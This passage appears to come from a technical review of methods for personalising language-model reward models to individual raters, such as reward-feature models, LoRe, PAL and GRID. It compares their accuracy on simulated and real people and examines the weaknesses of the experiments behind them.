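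These simulated people suit the method very well. Their preferences are linear in the hidden features by construction, they never make mistakes, and the new people care only about things the training raters cared about. Every new reward is therefore in the span of the true features, as it was in the 250-task navigation game.

Barreto and colleagues also gave 10 of a newcomer's choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked each to judge the next pair. Neither did better than chance. This is weak evidence against prompting, because both models date from 2024 and because the researchers told them to judge quality impartially and as objectively as possible, not to predict what this particular person would choose. A person's choices may depend on tastes that have little to do with quality in the usual sense, such as liking alliteration and disliking adverbs.

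### Features learned without telling raters apart

One control bears on whether components have to be learned from several rewards. Barreto and colleagues froze all of the ordinary reward model except its final layer, which they fitted anew to each newcomer's 10 comparisons. The adapted model predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 62.6% without adaptation and 70.5% for the reward-feature model with the same 10 comparisons. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters do not capture how people differ.

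This may be because of how they generated the raters. Each person likes a given feature with probability 0.7 and dislikes it otherwise, so the average weight on every feature is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average person's reward is therefore 0.4 times the sum of all 13 features. A network trained on pooled choices needs only that sum, so it can discard the information that distinguishes people who like long words from people who like adverbs. With the rater numbers, learning the separate features helps the network predict each person's choices.

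The control has a weakness, though, because its new final layer had 1,024 weights to fit, while the reward-feature model had 32. Ten comparisons might be too few to fit 1,024 weights even if the frozen features contained everything needed. Both models also used the same small learning rate and number of updates, which may have suited one better than the other. Reducing the ordinary model's features to 32 before fitting would help separate these explanations.

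Another test used existing reward models in place of people, with eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models have scored every answer. In each round, Barreto and colleagues trained on all but one reward model and then adapted to the one left out, using 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the ordinary model and the refitted one in most cases. Nobody had built these preferences from a known list of features, so this is better evidence than the results for simulated people. However, the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, which favours any method that adapts. Each reward model also reflects an average over many people, and the researchers conjecture that their method's advantage would be larger with individuals.

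### Weights that cannot be negative

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents almost the same model, developed at about the same time. The main difference is that *LoRe* requires each person's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1. *PAL* has the same restriction on its mixtures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent a newcomer who falls outside the range of its prototypes.

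Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, show that LoRe can need an extra feature when people want opposite things, because it doesn't allow negative weights. They simulated 60 people, who made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs of answers. With one learned feature, LoRe had to give everyone the same ranking, so it predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing. A version that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0% with one feature. LoRe needed two features, one for the preference and one for its opposite, to reach 88.8%.

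The reversed-sign problem also arises here. If every training rater likes detailed answers, a model with non-negative weights can fit their ratings without learning a feature for brevity, but it then cannot fit a new rater who wants short answers. A model with signed weights can fit both preferences with a single feature for detail, by giving it a negative weight for the new rater.

High accuracy for newcomers can also reflect a population whose preferences are easy to predict. Chen and colleagues report 91.6% accuracy from only 10 comparisons per newcomer on summaries of Reddit posts. That version of the dataset uses a rule to assign preferences, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones, so the comparisons only have to show which group the newcomer belongs to.

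### Tests with real people

The evidence from real people is much less encouraging. Bose and colleagues reported that their method, LoRe, reached 71% accuracy for newcomers in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, while a single shared reward reached 61%. Each newcomer had supplied only about four examples. But Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and correspondence with its developers indicated that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected them.

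Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether personal weights help. Their method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, so they can set all the deviations to zero and measure the change in accuracy. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, another large preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal weights did not improve accuracy for people with more than 250 comparisons either.

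The result for newcomers was similar. The researchers learned the features and shared weights from 140 people, then fitted individual deviations from those weights for 60 others. With five comparisons per person, adding the deviations lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With more comparisons, accuracy approached that of the shared weights alone but never exceeded it. The shared weights alone were 2.9 points more accurate on the newcomers than the original reward model. The shared weights therefore carried over to new people, but fitting individual differences gave no measurable benefit. In PRISM, too, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's did.

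The method can find personal preferences when they are strong and simple. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per person. Real differences between people may therefore be weaker or take another form.

The data may also contain few differences between raters. Chen and colleagues argue that many preference datasets are uniform because their creators gave raters strict rubrics, so the choices reflect the rubric more than the rater. On one dataset of generated images, their method needed only a single prototype, and so no personalisation, to beat the previous best method.

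The features may also help explain the negative result. Eldagla and colleagues built theirs as weighted sums of the outputs of a frozen reward model, which had learned from preferences without distinguishing between people. If the control by Barreto and colleagues is right, such a network may already have lost information about how people's preferences differ. The reward-feature model avoids this by training the whole network with rater numbers, so the negative result does not test it directly. The simulated people in the negative study cannot show whether this information was lost, because their preferences were defined as directions in the frozen model's outputs, which guaranteed that the method could express them.

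Some later methods train the whole network. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) fine-tunes a small language model to produce the features, and infers a probability distribution over a newcomer's weights instead of a single estimate. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's few comparisons by predicting their preferences between unrated answers, then training on the predictions. It reports higher average accuracy for newcomers than seven other methods on four benchmarks, two of which use choices by real people. This result is more hopeful, but a better shared reward would also raise accuracy for newcomers. Comparing each person's weights with a stranger's, as Eldagla and colleagues did, tests personalisation more directly.

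Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct trial with people in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They learned features from the choices of simulated users and then recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons, 15 to fit their weights on these features and 15 as a test, without knowing which were which. In the test, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

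Features learned from simulated people were thus somewhat useful for real people. But the tailored answers were compared with untailored ones, and an answer tailored to a different volunteer might also have won. For example, if most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, the same adjustment would have pleased most of them.

Shenfeld and colleagues also reduced the number of questions a new user has to answer. Each question asks the user to choose between two responses, and their program selects the pair for which the choice is most uncertain given the current estimate of the user's weights. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

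### Written wishes and named attributes

People could also describe what they want instead of comparing answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches using PRISM, whose participants had each written instructions for their ideal assistant. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers based on weights fitted to each person's comparisons won 76.7% of the time with five comparisons and 80.2% with ten.

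This suggests that choices reveal more about people's preferences than descriptions do, but the test was uneven. The method requires different people to judge the same answers, which rarely happened in PRISM, so the researchers had language models play the participants and supply the comparisons. A language model also judged the results. The weights could therefore adapt to a simulated participant's taste, while the instructions came from the real participant.

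If the learned features had names, people could set their own weights. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label their learned features, and its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", were close to some of the attributes used to create the simulated users. That simulated population was simple, with seven attributes and two traits per person, and real preferences may not yield such clear labels. Different sets of features can also fit the same choices, so a label describes only the set that training happened to find.

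Barreto and colleagues tested their model on raters who each cared about one attribute of an answer (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions). With weights fitted to between two and eight comparisons, the model correctly predicted 61.6% of choices, about the same as the 61.5% reported for an earlier method. These were the same four raters used in training, so even raters the model had been trained on, each with a single criterion, were hard to predict from so few examples. They also suggest adding hand-written features, such as one for factual accuracy, to the learned ones. A developer could then introduce a new criterion without waiting for raters to reveal it, as long as there is a reliable way to measure it.

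### Separating shared goals from individual ones

*Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Kyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRID, a method that splits each agent's reward into a general part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part, which is discarded. Pedestrians at a crossing, for example, have different destinations but all obey the signal. GRID needs to know each agent's reward in advance, either from the environment or from inverse reinforcement learning, so it starts with much more information than a set of comparisons provides.

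Like other decompositions, this split is not unique, so GRID gives the individual part a much smaller network and adds a training term that favours the general part. In one test, three agents had the rewards cos(x) + x, cos(x) and cos(x) − x. GRID correctly put the cosine, up to a constant, in the general part and the linear terms in the individual parts. When Chang and colleagues enlarged the individual network and removed the extra training term, the general part became zero everywhere. When they restored the term but kept the larger network, some of the cosine ended up in the individual parts. So GRID's success here depended on individual preferences being simpler than the shared reward, which may not be true of people.

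They then tested a new preference in a four-lane driving simulator. Three agents were all rewarded for driving fast without crashing, and each was also rewarded for driving in a different one of the first three lanes. The researchers trained a policy on the general reward alone, then fine-tuned it to prefer the fourth lane, with a penalty for straying far from the original policy. During fine-tuning they withheld the rewards for speed and safety to see whether the policy would keep what it had learned.

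| Starting policy | Time in the fourth lane, as a share of the maximum | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| GRID's general reward | 34.9% | 37.9 |
| Full reward, with a preference for the first lane | 30.2% | 34.9 |
| Imitation of all three agents | 27.2% | 32.0 |
| Reward inferred from all three agents together | 18.8% | 26.0 |

GRID clearly beat the policy whose reward came from mixing the three agents' behaviour, and it kept driving safely without a reward for doing so. Its lead over the policy in the second row, which had learned from an undivided reward with the wrong lane preference, is less certain. The gap of 4.7 percentage points is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Grimm and Singh's Atari test lacked this kind of control, which suggests here that much of the benefit came from starting with a competent driver. The researchers also supplied the fourth-lane preference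 as a ready-made reward, so the new task reused the learned policy but not the learned individual rewards.
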